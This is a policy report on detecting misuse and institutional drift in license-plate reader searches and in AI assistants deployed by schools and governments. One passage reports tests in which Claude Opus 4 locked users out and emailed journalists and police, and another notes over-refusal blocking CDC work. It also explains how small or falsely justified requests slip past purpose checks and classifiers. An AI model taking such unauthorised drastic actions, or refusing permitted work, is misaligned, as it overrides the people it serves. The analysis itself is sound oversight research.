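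Most of the published results come from Georgia. In July, Flock Safety (2026) announced in *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* that Albany's police had dismissed five officers, who were then arrested. The company called it the first publicly confirmed case of its Audit Assistance tool helping to identify alleged misconduct. Croft (2026) reports in *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* that Savannah fired six police employees in August after the software flagged possible misuse. The city's mayor said, "The safeguards worked." Bibb County's sheriff credited the tool with exposing three former deputies, whom his office arrested on accusations of tracking people they had personal relationships with.

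Other cases in Georgia also came from audits, though it is unclear whether those audits used Audit Assistance. DeKalb County suspended eight police employees but did not fire or charge them. In Conyers, an audit found that a dispatch supervisor had used Flock more than 30 times in about three months for reasons unrelated to police work, and she faces criminal charges. Many of the accusations in these cases have not reached a verdict.

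*Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in the Institute for Justice's database in late August. Police departments in Georgia may have looked harder for misuse, and each arrest gives the neighbouring sheriff a reason to look too, so the count doesn't mean that a third of American misuse happens there.

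The database has since grown to 279 incidents. It is the most comprehensive public list, but the total is not a count of dishonest officers because it also includes wrongful stops, camera errors and cameras in Maine that kept data longer than state law allows. Misuse by a single officer can still be extensive. In one case, Texas prosecutors accuse an officer of looking up his former girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times.

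It also records cases that outsiders found first. A deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, and his department learned of the searches after reporters noticed unusual patterns in the department's audit data. Departments elsewhere in Florida and in Illinois put officers on leave after reporters asked about their searches.

### When the new use is the normal use

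A published scoring system shows why a check of this kind can miss institutional drift. Have I Been Flocked's *Search Anomaly Index (SAI)* comes from a website that collects Flock logs and scores each search by how far it departs from the same user's habits. It works out the block of hours in which the user normally runs 85% of their searches. It then compares the number of searches in the current hour, and the number of devices searched, with the user's past averages. For each, it calculates

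*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is the current value, *μ* the user's average and *σ* the usual spread around it. The number of searches counts for twice as much as the number of devices, and a search outside the user's normal hours gets a fivefold penalty. In the site's example, an officer who normally runs about five searches an hour at 3 pm runs five, which the index scores as normal. The same officer gets a high score for searching at 2 am, when their average is 0.1 searches an hour.

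Suppose a Buford officer checks three families' cars at ten on a Tuesday morning, on the usual networks, as he did last Tuesday. His score is close to zero. The index ignores the reason given for a search, so entering "RV" instead of "stolen vehicle" does not change the score. A recruit with little history does not stand out either, because the index fills the gaps with the organisation's median values, which in Buford would come largely from colleagues running residency checks.

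Audit Assistance may use better signals than this. If it keeps a record of what each agency searched for in its first months, it could detect new or growing purposes. But comparing searches with an agency's "typical usage" would work poorly in Buford, where residency checks made up more than half of all searches. The comparison would treat those checks as typical and a search for a stolen car as less typical.

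*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database* explains that an insider can do harm through actions that are each authorised and would be legitimate in another context. To judge them, an investigator may need staff records, project assignments and working hours. This information helps to catch an employee who opens files for a project he isn't on, but it helps much less with drift, because once a department has taken on a new job, its staff records will list people as assigned to that job.

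Two cases in the Institute for Justice's database show other ways of finding institutional problems. Henrico County, Virginia, removed its fire marshals' access to Flock after an internal review, because state law prohibits such use. A check for irregular habits would have missed a fire marshal who searched every working day. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data, and the city shut off its cameras. Reading the list of users could have exposed either problem without any statistics.

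Have I Been Flocked, the website behind the index, also counts searches by subject. It checks the 337 million known searches for reasons that refer to immigration enforcement, protests, religious gatherings or journalists. This count can reveal drift that the index would miss, but only when officers enter an honest reason. The collection is also incomplete, and many of the logs it receives are redacted.

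### How many alarms are right

Even for individual misuse, a check that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a police force runs 1,000,000 searches, of which 500 are improper, and its software flags 80% of the improper searches and 1% of the proper ones. It would flag 400 improper searches and 9,995 proper ones.

| | Improper searches | Proper searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
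| Flagged | 400 | 9,995 | 10,395 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,505 | 989,605 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of improper searches that the software catches, is 400/500, or 80%. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 400/10,395, or about 4%. A reviewer would go through about 26 alarms to find one improper search, and at five minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take almost 870 hours. Precision is low because proper searches outnumber improper ones by about 2,000 to one, not because the software is especially bad. Even a small error rate on proper searches can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. For half its alarms to be right while it still caught 400 improper searches, the software would have to wrongly flag only 0.04% of proper searches.

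Grouping the alarms by officer makes repeated misuse much easier to find. Suppose 1,000 officers each ran 1,000 of those searches, and five of them were stalkers who ran 100 improper searches each. An honest officer would collect about 10 false alarms, and a stalker about 89 alarms in total. A supervisor who sorted officers by their number of alarms would see the five at the top. In practice, officers on night shifts would collect extra false alarms and make the ranking less reliable. Still, grouping by officer is probably why automatic tools can find people who searched for an ex hundreds of times. Sorting would not help if 500 different officers had each run one of the 500 improper searches.

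Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reports that an audit of 115,578 searches flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review. The city stressed that a flag did not necessarily mean a violation, and the police chief expected the follow-up investigation to take up to 60 days. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged more than 1,100 searches, so Atlanta's must have been far more selective. People can properly investigate 79 cases, but the low figure doesn't show that misuse is rare in Atlanta, because a very selective check may also miss many improper searches.

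The evidence for Audit Assistance has the same gap. Flock says that departments identified more misuse once they had the tool, which may well be true. But the ACLU objects that the tool could be catching 95% of violators or 5%, and a growing number of arrests doesn't show which, because it doesn't measure recall. Six dismissals in Savannah would be an excellent result if seven employees misused the system, but a poor one if sixty did. The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to test the tool.

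### Measuring what the check misses

An evaluator can measure recall by planting test cases. She might arrange 50 cases of improper-looking searches for city-owned cars, so that nobody's movements are exposed, and give a sealed list to somebody outside the police. The cases should range from crude misuse, such as searching one plate thirty times in a night, to what a careful stalker would do, such as searching once a day during working hours under a plausible case number. If the tool flags 40 of the 50, its recall on these cases is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between about 67% and 89%.

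The result applies only to the kinds of misuse she thought of. If she planted mostly midnight searches, a tool that catches all of those but misses the lunchtime ones will still score well, so she should report a separate score for each kind.

She can avoid relying on her imagination by checking a random sample of unflagged searches against the case files. From the results, she estimates how many improper searches the tool missed and calculates its recall. Rare misuse requires a very large sample. In the example of 1,000,000 searches, only 100 of the 989,605 unflagged searches are improper, so she would need to check nearly 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. She can check fewer by sampling more heavily where misuse seems more likely, such as repeated searches without an arrest, and then adjusting the estimate for the extra sampling.

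An easier test uses cases that come to light in other ways. If victims and reporters expose 20 officers, the department can check how many its tool had already flagged. Five would suggest a recall of roughly 25%, although the cases that reporters find may be more blatant than the rest.

Drift needs a separate test. The evaluator can copy an old log, change the reason on 2% of the searches to a use that the town excludes, and run the tool on the altered copy. The changed searches should be spread across all officers and normal working hours. A tool that catches most of the stalking cases she planted may miss this change entirely, while a simple count of reasons would show the new category immediately. Flock could publish the results of both tests without revealing any criteria that a stalker could use.

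## What an AI model and its provider can notice

A count of log entries can reveal a new use only after people have begun it. A language model reads each request before answering, so it could in principle notice a new use at the first attempt.

Suppose a school district buys an assistant built on a commercial model. The model receives its instructions and the current conversation or task. Unless it has a memory, it doesn't have access to what the same person asked yesterday. The provider can look for patterns across all the district's requests, but it rarely learns what staff do with the answers. The district sees the consequences, such as which pupils it suspends and which families the police visit.

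The company that builds an assistant on the provider's model is often separate from both the provider and the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the gaps between what the three know. Perhaps none of them sees enough to recognise that the system's purpose has changed.

### Checking a request against the purpose

The deployer writes the purpose into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. The model then compares each request with that purpose and answers, asks a question or refuses. It can also flag the request for human review.

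A hypothetical school uses an AI assistant to check pupils' school documents for signs of self-harm. The assistant is instructed to help the counselling team find pupils who may be in danger, to give names only to counsellors, and not to assess pupils' opinions or conduct. An assistant principal then asks it to list the pupils who have criticised teachers.

A check on data access would let the request through, because the assistant already reads these documents every day. A check on purpose should stop it, because criticising a teacher is not a sign of self-harm, the instructions exclude opinions, and the person asking is not a counsellor. The assistant should refuse, explain its purpose and say who at the school can change that purpose.

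Other requests are less clear. If a counsellor asks which pupils have suddenly become hostile to staff, the assistant should ask why the counsellor wants to know, because a sudden change in mood can be a warning sign. It should answer without asking for a reason if a counsellor wants to know whether a bleak poem fits with a pupil's earlier writing. The school should log each refusal and send the record to someone other than the assistant principal, because a refusal may be the first sign of a new use.

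Refusing too much can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Disease experts presumably have good reasons to ask things that would look alarming from a stranger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its mission.

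The main weakness of this check is that the deployer writes the purpose. If the head teacher changes "self-harm" to "wellbeing and conduct" and adds the assistant principal to the permitted users, the model will probably produce the list, because it cannot detect that its instructions used to be narrower. The check can therefore catch a user who departs from the school's stated purpose, but it will usually miss a change the school makes to the purpose itself. The school can partly fix this by keeping dated copies of the system prompt with its baseline and having a second person approve every edit.

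### Contextual integrity

A school can also misuse what a pupil wrote without changing the purpose of its software, as with the Durham alert that led to a family learning about their child's sexuality or gender identity. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, helps explain what went wrong.

Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A pupil who tells a counsellor about a breakdown expects the counsellor to keep it confidential, except perhaps in an emergency. If the counsellor passes it to the assistant principal for a disciplinary hearing, the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information is the same. A model can check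 all five before it answers.

Norms drift too, so after five years of sending night alerts to the police, a school's staff may regard that as normal. Nissenbaum therefore judges a new flow of information by whether it serves the aims of the setting, which in a school include pupils' education and welfare. This is a better test than custom, but people who disagree about discipline will also disagree about what serves pupils' welfare.

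The idea matters more as agents move between settings. An agent that reads a teacher's work email and books her medical appointment can carry details from one task to the other. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act does not adequately address this.

### How well models keep to a setting or a task

*PrivacyLens* (Yijia Shao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models respect such norms by comparing what they say about a flow of information with what they do as agents. Models often recognized that a disclosure was inappropriate but made it anyway. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%. Asking a model whether it would respect a norm is therefore a poor way to predict its behavior.

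*CIMemories*, published in November 2025 by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests whether models that remember their users disclose personal information inappropriately. The researchers invented people with more than 100 personal details each, and gave models tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate. The highest rate of inappropriate disclosure was 69%. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% on a single task, but it rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the model ran the same prompts five times, because each run could leak different details. Telling models to be careful with privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

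The increase matters to a deployer because an assistant can pass a short trial before the school buys it and still disclose a lot over a year of ordinary use.

*OffTopicEval* (Jingdi Lei and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the school's problem. It gave 20 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) a specific job, then asked them questions inside and outside that job. To score well, a model had to answer the questions that belonged to the job and refuse the rest. The best models, from Mistral and Qwen, scored about 80% and 78%, while Llama-3 scored about 24%. Reminding models of their instructions helped a lot, raising one Llama version's score by 41%.

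Current models are probably better at this, but a question about an unrelated subject is much easier to recognise than function creep. The assistant principal's request concerns the school's own pupils and uses documents the assistant was built to read. Even Purpose IR, which was designed to limit what an agent keeps, failed in about one test case in six.

### What the provider can see

Providers set limits on use that apply regardless of the deployer's system prompt. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools unless this is necessary for medical or safety reasons. They also forbid building face-recognition databases without consent and using personal traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A school could probably look for signs of self-harm under these policies, but would probably violate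 them if it later ranked pupils by how resentful they seemed.

To enforce such policies, providers use classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect prohibited uses as they happen and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Classifiers work best on uses that are recognisable from a single exchange, such as a request to identify a stranger from a photograph. A classifier might not flag a list of pupils who criticise teachers as surveillance if it has no record of the school's original purpose for the system.

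A provider can notice more by grouping summaries of many conversations. In December 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use a model without having staff read their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, titles each group and arranges the groups by subject. It discards groups from too few users, and another model checks the rest for private information.

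Clio revealed a coordinated network of accounts using Claude to write spam that would push websites up search results. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so no check on a single conversation would have found the operation.

Anthropic later used the method for its Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and sorts conversations by the kind of work people do with Claude. These published summaries show broad changes in use, but they are of little help to a single school because the privacy rules discard small groups of conversations, such as those from one school's new use of an assistant. A provider could instead send each customer a private monthly summary of its own use to compare with the baseline. If "signs of self-harm" fell from 95% of requests to 60% while "complaints about staff" rose from zero to 30%, the school would know what to ask about.

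Providers have also banned customers for building monitoring tools. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored Western social media for calls to protest. The users said the tool's reports went to Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI reported more bans, including one of a user who had wanted help planning a system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn about Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

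These users described their purpose quite openly, which made them easier to detect. They also seem to have wanted surveillance tools from the start, so the bans show that a provider can find a prohibited use but give little evidence of whether it would notice a permitted use becoming a prohibited one. The reports also don't show how many similar customers the company missed. Tan and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that platforms without access to their customers' data struggle to tell whether customers are using a system to cause harm.

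### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government clashed over military use of Claude and who sets a model's purpose. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed more than the commercial one, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

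In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop those two.

A January memo from the Department of War (2026) called for models without usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations, which belong to the commander-in-chief. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a department spokesman said in February that it had no interest in the disputed power to conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

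The department's practical worry was that a supplier might interfere during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to waiting for a company's permission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, argues that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

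In February, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's side in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people.

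That is an argument about function creep, because records that were of limited use separately gain a new use when software can combine them. The department's January memo also makes combining records easier, since officials who refuse a data request from its AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, though it does not mention surveillance of Americans. ACLU and CDT's *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) offered the court a brief on how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

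On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. According to an April court order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the decision.

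The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here". She found no evidence that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model to change it or shut it down.

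Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged the designation under the other law in a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the department two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

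The Californian ruling remained in effect after the Washington one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

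Neither court decided who should set the purpose of a deployed model. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that plenty of others had never raised such concerns. A provider's limit therefore protects people only while the customer can't easily buy the same ability elsewhere. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the Californian ruling, but EFF thinks Congress should set limits on surveillance, rather than leaving them to contract talks with a company. A law would at least bind the department whichever model it used.

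As a baseline, "any lawful use" has the same fault as "public safety". With it, an auditor could identify a use that breaks the law, but not a lawful use that departs from the department's purpose in buying the model. Anthropic's two exclusions were more specific, though someone would still have had to define "mass surveillance".

Anthropic's limits on the department's use of Claude existed only in the contract, and the company could not check compliance because it couldn't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the system couldn't block anything. If analysts had started using Claude to compile profiles of Americans, the company would probably have learned about it from news reports.

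### Small steps, false reasons and unwatched models

A user can also use a system for an excluded purpose by making requests that each look harmless. The assistant principal might ask the school's AI model to summarise this term's essays by theme, then say which ones mention staff, note the tone of each, and add the authors' names for filing. If he does this in a single conversation, a careful model might notice that he is compiling a list of which students wrote about staff and in what tone. It almost certainly won't notice if he spreads the requests over four days or if four colleagues make one each.

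Each step can be sensible and taken in good faith. For example, a school counsellor may ask for essays about stress, find that many concern one teacher, and pass them to a colleague who handles complaints. The school then has a file of pupils who complain about a teacher. The provider could see the pattern across the account, but it would need to know the school's original purpose to recognise that the pattern mattered.

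People can also lie to a model about their purpose, as police officers do in search logs. If the assistant principal says he needs the list because a pupil has threatened to hurt herself, the model can't check. A school can make lying harder by taking the user's role from the login instead of the conversation, so that the assistant principal can't claim to be a counsellor. It can also require the number of an open case for any request that produces names, although a user can still give a real case number with a false reason, as happens with police searches.

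A deployer can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider sees the requests, and can retrain it to refuse less. OpenAI believed that the social-media monitoring tool in its February 2025 report ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI's ban may have deprived the developers of a helpful coding assistant, but it did not affect the model in their product.

Running a model locally also has an advantage, because pupils' essays never leave the school. A closed model does not guarantee that anyone monitors how it is used, as Claude Gov shows. In either case, the deployer has to keep its own log and compare it with the baseline.

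### Whether a model should report its user

Some models with access to email have contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described tests in which the model's users appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. When the model had control of a computer and was told to take initiative, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police.

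*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (November 2025) tested models in a range of staged cases of misconduct. The rate of reporting varied widely between model families. Instructions to act morally raised it substantially, while a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. An organisation could hardly rely on this reporting as a safeguard, because it depends so much on how the organisation words its instructions.

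The best argument for letting models report institutional drift is that often no one else will. Staff who regard the new use as normal have no reason to complain, and the people it affects may never hear of it. If a school's assistant were compiling weekly lists of pupils who voice criticism, a message from the assistant to a regulator might be the only way anyone outside the school would find out. Societies protect human whistleblowers for much the same reason.

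But a model usually knows much less than a human whistleblower. It can't ask a colleague whether the lawyers approved the list, and somebody could plant false documents to make it accuse an innocent person. A model can also be confused, as Claude was when it tried to alert security in the vending-machine experiment.

The assistant would also make many false reports. Suppose it handles a million conversations, ten of which involve serious wrongdoing, and it wrongly reports one in a thousand of the others. It would send about 1,000 false reports to catch at most ten real cases. Each false report could give a stranger private information about pupils or patients, which would itself break contextual integrity.

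Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, from January 2026, accepts that reporting to outsiders without authorisation could be right in principle. It asks Claude to rule this out for now because the model's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has made no arrangements for such reporting. That seems right at present. A model can still refuse to help and say why, and the deployer can authorise it in advance to alert a named person, such as a data-protection officer. This works against institutional drift only if that person is independent of the managers who want the new use.

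Providers face a similar choice, though they can have people review a case first. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that, to respect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases. Some American schools, however, send their self-harm alerts straight to the police.

### The provider's own records

To notice patterns across an account, a provider has to keep or at least process what people write. Those conversations may include medical worries, legal problems and drafts of complaints against an employer, so the records can themselves be put to new uses. A provider might want to use them to train models or sell advertising, and police or litigants can demand them.

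This has already happened in a copyright case. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence that the model reproduced their articles. The order lasted until late September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users had no part in the lawsuit and had been asking for things like recipes and advice.

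A provider can reduce the risk by deleting conversations quickly and keeping only grouped counts. Clio's minimum group size also helps, since a count of 5,000 conversations about divorce reveals little about any one person. But a provider that keeps nothing can't find out later when a customer's use began to change, and some large customers have contracts under which it stores none of their conversations.

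A deployer can avoid part of this conflict by doing the grouping itself. The school already holds its pupils' essays, so it could sort the assistant's requests by purpose on its own computers, keep the monthly counts and delete the text. The provider would then need no extra data about the pupils. But the school would hold the counts, and if it has come to regard lists of critical pupils as normal, it may see nothing worrying in them.

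## Checks by outsiders: records requests, auditors and regulators

People inside an organisation often notice a colleague who abuses a system. In Chesterfield County, Virginia, an intelligence investigator faces criminal charges after other employees reported concerns about her use of Flock, according to the Institute for Justice. Staff have much less reason to report something they all do. More than half of the plate searches by Buford's school police were residency checks. The district benefited because it could turn away families who lived elsewhere, which gave it an interest in treating the searches as normal that outsiders did not share.

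An internal audit can still find a new use of a system when someone outside the organization benefits from it. Berkeley's police, for example, had little to gain by defending other agencies' searches of the city's Flock data. When they audited the data in July 2025, they found that outside agencies had searched it with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees the department.

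A police department may check the purposes of its own searches less closely than an outsider would. The police in Lincoln, California, review a sample of their Flock searches twice a year. *Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026), a sergeant's January 2026 report to his chief, found that all 15 searches in the sample had a legitimate law-enforcement purpose, although users had twice left out a case number. A new use that made up 5% of searches would be missing from a random sample of 15 nearly half the time. Even if the sample had included one, it would probably have passed, because "legitimate law enforcement purpose" is almost as broad a standard as "public safety".

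Such audits also do little to persuade critics. Police in Troy, New York, led an audit that was supposed to help settle a dispute about how to regulate the city's cameras, but officials then disagreed about whether the audit was sufficient (Ashley, 2026, *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations*).

### How to request the logs

Public-records laws let people ask a government body for its documents, so a researcher does not have to rely on a department's goodwill. The University of Washington researchers who found three routes from local cameras to immigration agencies used these laws systematically. Their procedure, which UWCHR began in July 2025, would work for most public systems that keep an audit log:

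1. List the agencies that use the system. UWCHR sent requests to 48 law-enforcement agencies in Washington.
2. Ask each agency for the same documents. UWCHR modelled its requests on those of an earlier requester, Rose Terse, so that it could compare the answers. It asked for the Organization Audit, which lists searches by the agency's own staff, the Network Audit, which lists outsiders' searches of the agency's cameras, and the Network Sharing report, which lists the organisations with direct access.
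3. Compare the sharing report with the Network Audit. If an organisation appears in the log but not on the sharing list, it got in some other way. UWCHR found the Border Patrol in ten departments' data like this.
4. Compare the reach of the agency's own searches with the list of networks open to it. Renton's list named 91 organisations, but its officers' searches covered up to 6,511 networks.
5. Look for revealing words in the reason field, then look for the same search in other agencies' logs.
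6. Ask the agency about doubtful entries. UWCHR first suspected that "bp", which a SeaTac officer had entered as a reason, meant Border Patrol. After publication the city said it meant Bellevue Police. UWCHR took the case out of its findings, though it could not verify the explanation.

By October 2025 UWCHR had reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions, but many had not supplied all three documents. Some records officers had never received such a request and did not seem to know how to get the reports out of Flock's system.

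When an agency hasn't answered a records request, other agencies' logs can reveal some of its searches. Police in Puyallup, Washington, had not yet disclosed their searches from July 2025, but the log from Chehalis, another city in the state, shows that Puyallup police searched Chehalis's cameras on 16 July. They gave the reason as "USPIS", the US Postal Inspection Service, which has reportedly helped with immigration enforcement.

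### What one town's log reveals

A nationwide search leaves an entry in the log of every network it reaches, so one town's log can show what police are doing across the country.

DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) analyses five months of Network Audits from a rural county in North Carolina. They contain 6,389,309 searches by 4,129 agencies. Police in Houston, more than 1,200 miles away, ran the most, with 327,222, and the FBI ran 92,716. In a sample of 300,000 searches, 84.4% covered more than 1,000 networks, and none covered only one.

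A researcher who can't get Houston's log can thus read many of its searches in North Carolina records. Other small places hold similar records. HaveIBeenFlocked's *December 2025 Data update from Arkansas (The Big One)* (2025) lists 9,978,105 entries in the Network Audit of Pea Ridge, Arkansas, over 19 months. One cooperative records clerk can expose practices in thousands of departments that would have refused a request. But a distant town's log doesn't include searches that officers limit to nearby cameras.

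### Refusals and redactions

Some agencies block records requests by saying they have nothing to release. The city of Sedro-Woolley told UWCHR that it had never run either audit report in Flock, so no records existed. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that the reports were not public records because the cities had not reviewed them. UWCHR appealed, but Kent rejected its appeal in August 2025. Under this argument, a city can avoid disclosure by never checking who searches its cameras.

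Even lawyers who use the argument have doubts about it. *Flock vs. FOIA*, an article by H.C. van Pelt on the campaign site HaveIBeenFlocked, quotes emails between lawyers for Prosser about one of Terse's requests. One lawyer acknowledged that cities have to pull data from a database on request. She settled on the position that the logs were "not a record yet", but added that "we're on thin ice". Her partner drafted a refusal and asked city staff whether they were sure they didn't want to turn the cameras off. Prosser turned them off two months later, in January 2026.

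The Californian city of El Cajon released its logs but removed the most useful parts. In February 2026 it supplied about 30 months of records with every number plate and search reason redacted, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026). The city cited exemptions for police investigation files and personal privacy, but did not explain which fields it had withheld or why. There is a good case for hiding the plates, but hiding all the reasons is harder to justify, because a reason such as "stolen vehicle" identifies nobody.

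A log that omits the reasons for searches can reveal new users but not new purposes. In El Cajon's redacted logs, the number of officers using the system stayed fairly steady, but the average per user rose from around 15 searches a month in 2023 to about 41 in April 2025. That could reflect a new task, a crime wave or a habit of searching more often, and the reasons might have shown which. According to the Network Audit, 3,000 to 3,500 outside agencies, most of them from other states, searched the city's data each month until March 2025. In April the number fell to 558, probably because Flock had switched off nationwide sharing for its Californian customers.

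Flock has encouraged such redactions. Van Pelt quotes a company guide that advises customers to consider removing plates, search reasons and case numbers before they release logs. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company also removed officers' names, plates, vehicle details and free-text reasons from the Network Audits it gives its customers. Six months earlier, Langley had written that every search and its reason would be preserved permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras the search included. The searching agency may still hold the details, but a town in Washington whose cameras were included in a Texas sheriff's search would have to ask the sheriff for them.

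Departments can also disclose that something went wrong without saying what. In October 2026, Little Rock, Arkansas, suspended three police officers with pay over their use of Flock. The Institute for Justice lists the officers as unnamed and the misuse as unspecified. An outsider can't tell whether the officers were following former partners or doing something common in the department.

### Auditors, lawsuits and regulators

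Other outside checks differ in how much information they get and what they can force an organisation to do.

| Check | Information available | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Records request | Existing documents, often redacted | A court can order disclosure |
| Public audit | Internal records and staff | Varies, but usually includes published findings |
| Attorney general's lawsuit | Evidence about a suspected breach of law | A court can order changes |
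| Privacy regulator | How an organisation uses personal data | Strong against companies, often weaker against police |
| Civilian audit | Whatever the department provides | Usually only recommendations |
| Transparency page | Whatever the department publishes | None |

In an August 2025 audit, the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by letting Customs and Border Protection search Illinois plate data through its National Lookup feature, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. The Secretary of State held the company responsible, whereas UWCHR could not tell from local agencies' records in Washington who had given the Border Patrol access. Evanston and Oak Park, two Chicago suburbs, dropped Flock at about the same time as the audit.

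An auditor can also notice that a programme has outgrown its approval. In Austin, a council resolution required a review of the city's plate readers. According to the City of Austin auditor's report, the police and Flock put up 40 fixed cameras from March 2024. In September the police added more than 200 cameras on vehicles, from another company, Axon, and by April 2025 there were nearly 500 vehicle cameras. Anyone who followed only the Flock contract would have missed most of the growth. Auditors don't always need much data. The SafeWA auditors uncovered the police requests by asking who had been given access.

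Police in Alexandria, Virginia, say that state law bars a traditional outside audit of their license plate readers. Belmore reported in October that the department had not decided who would review its audits (*Alexandria police still haven't decided who will review their license plate reader*, 2026). By then, the Alexandria Times had obtained audit reports and emails that showed at least 56 apparent misuses, most of them searches without a case number or an adequate explanation. A national survey published the same week found that respondents wanted independent audits more than any other safeguard.

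A lawsuit can force a city to change, but only if the new use breaks a law. On 3 October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued El Cajon for sharing license plate data with agencies outside the state, which he says violates a state law on plate readers. Winning the suit would not stop El Cajon's own officers from starting to use the data for noise complaints or checks on job applicants. Lawsuits are also slow. Most of the out-of-state agencies had disappeared from El Cajon's log about six months before Bonta sued.

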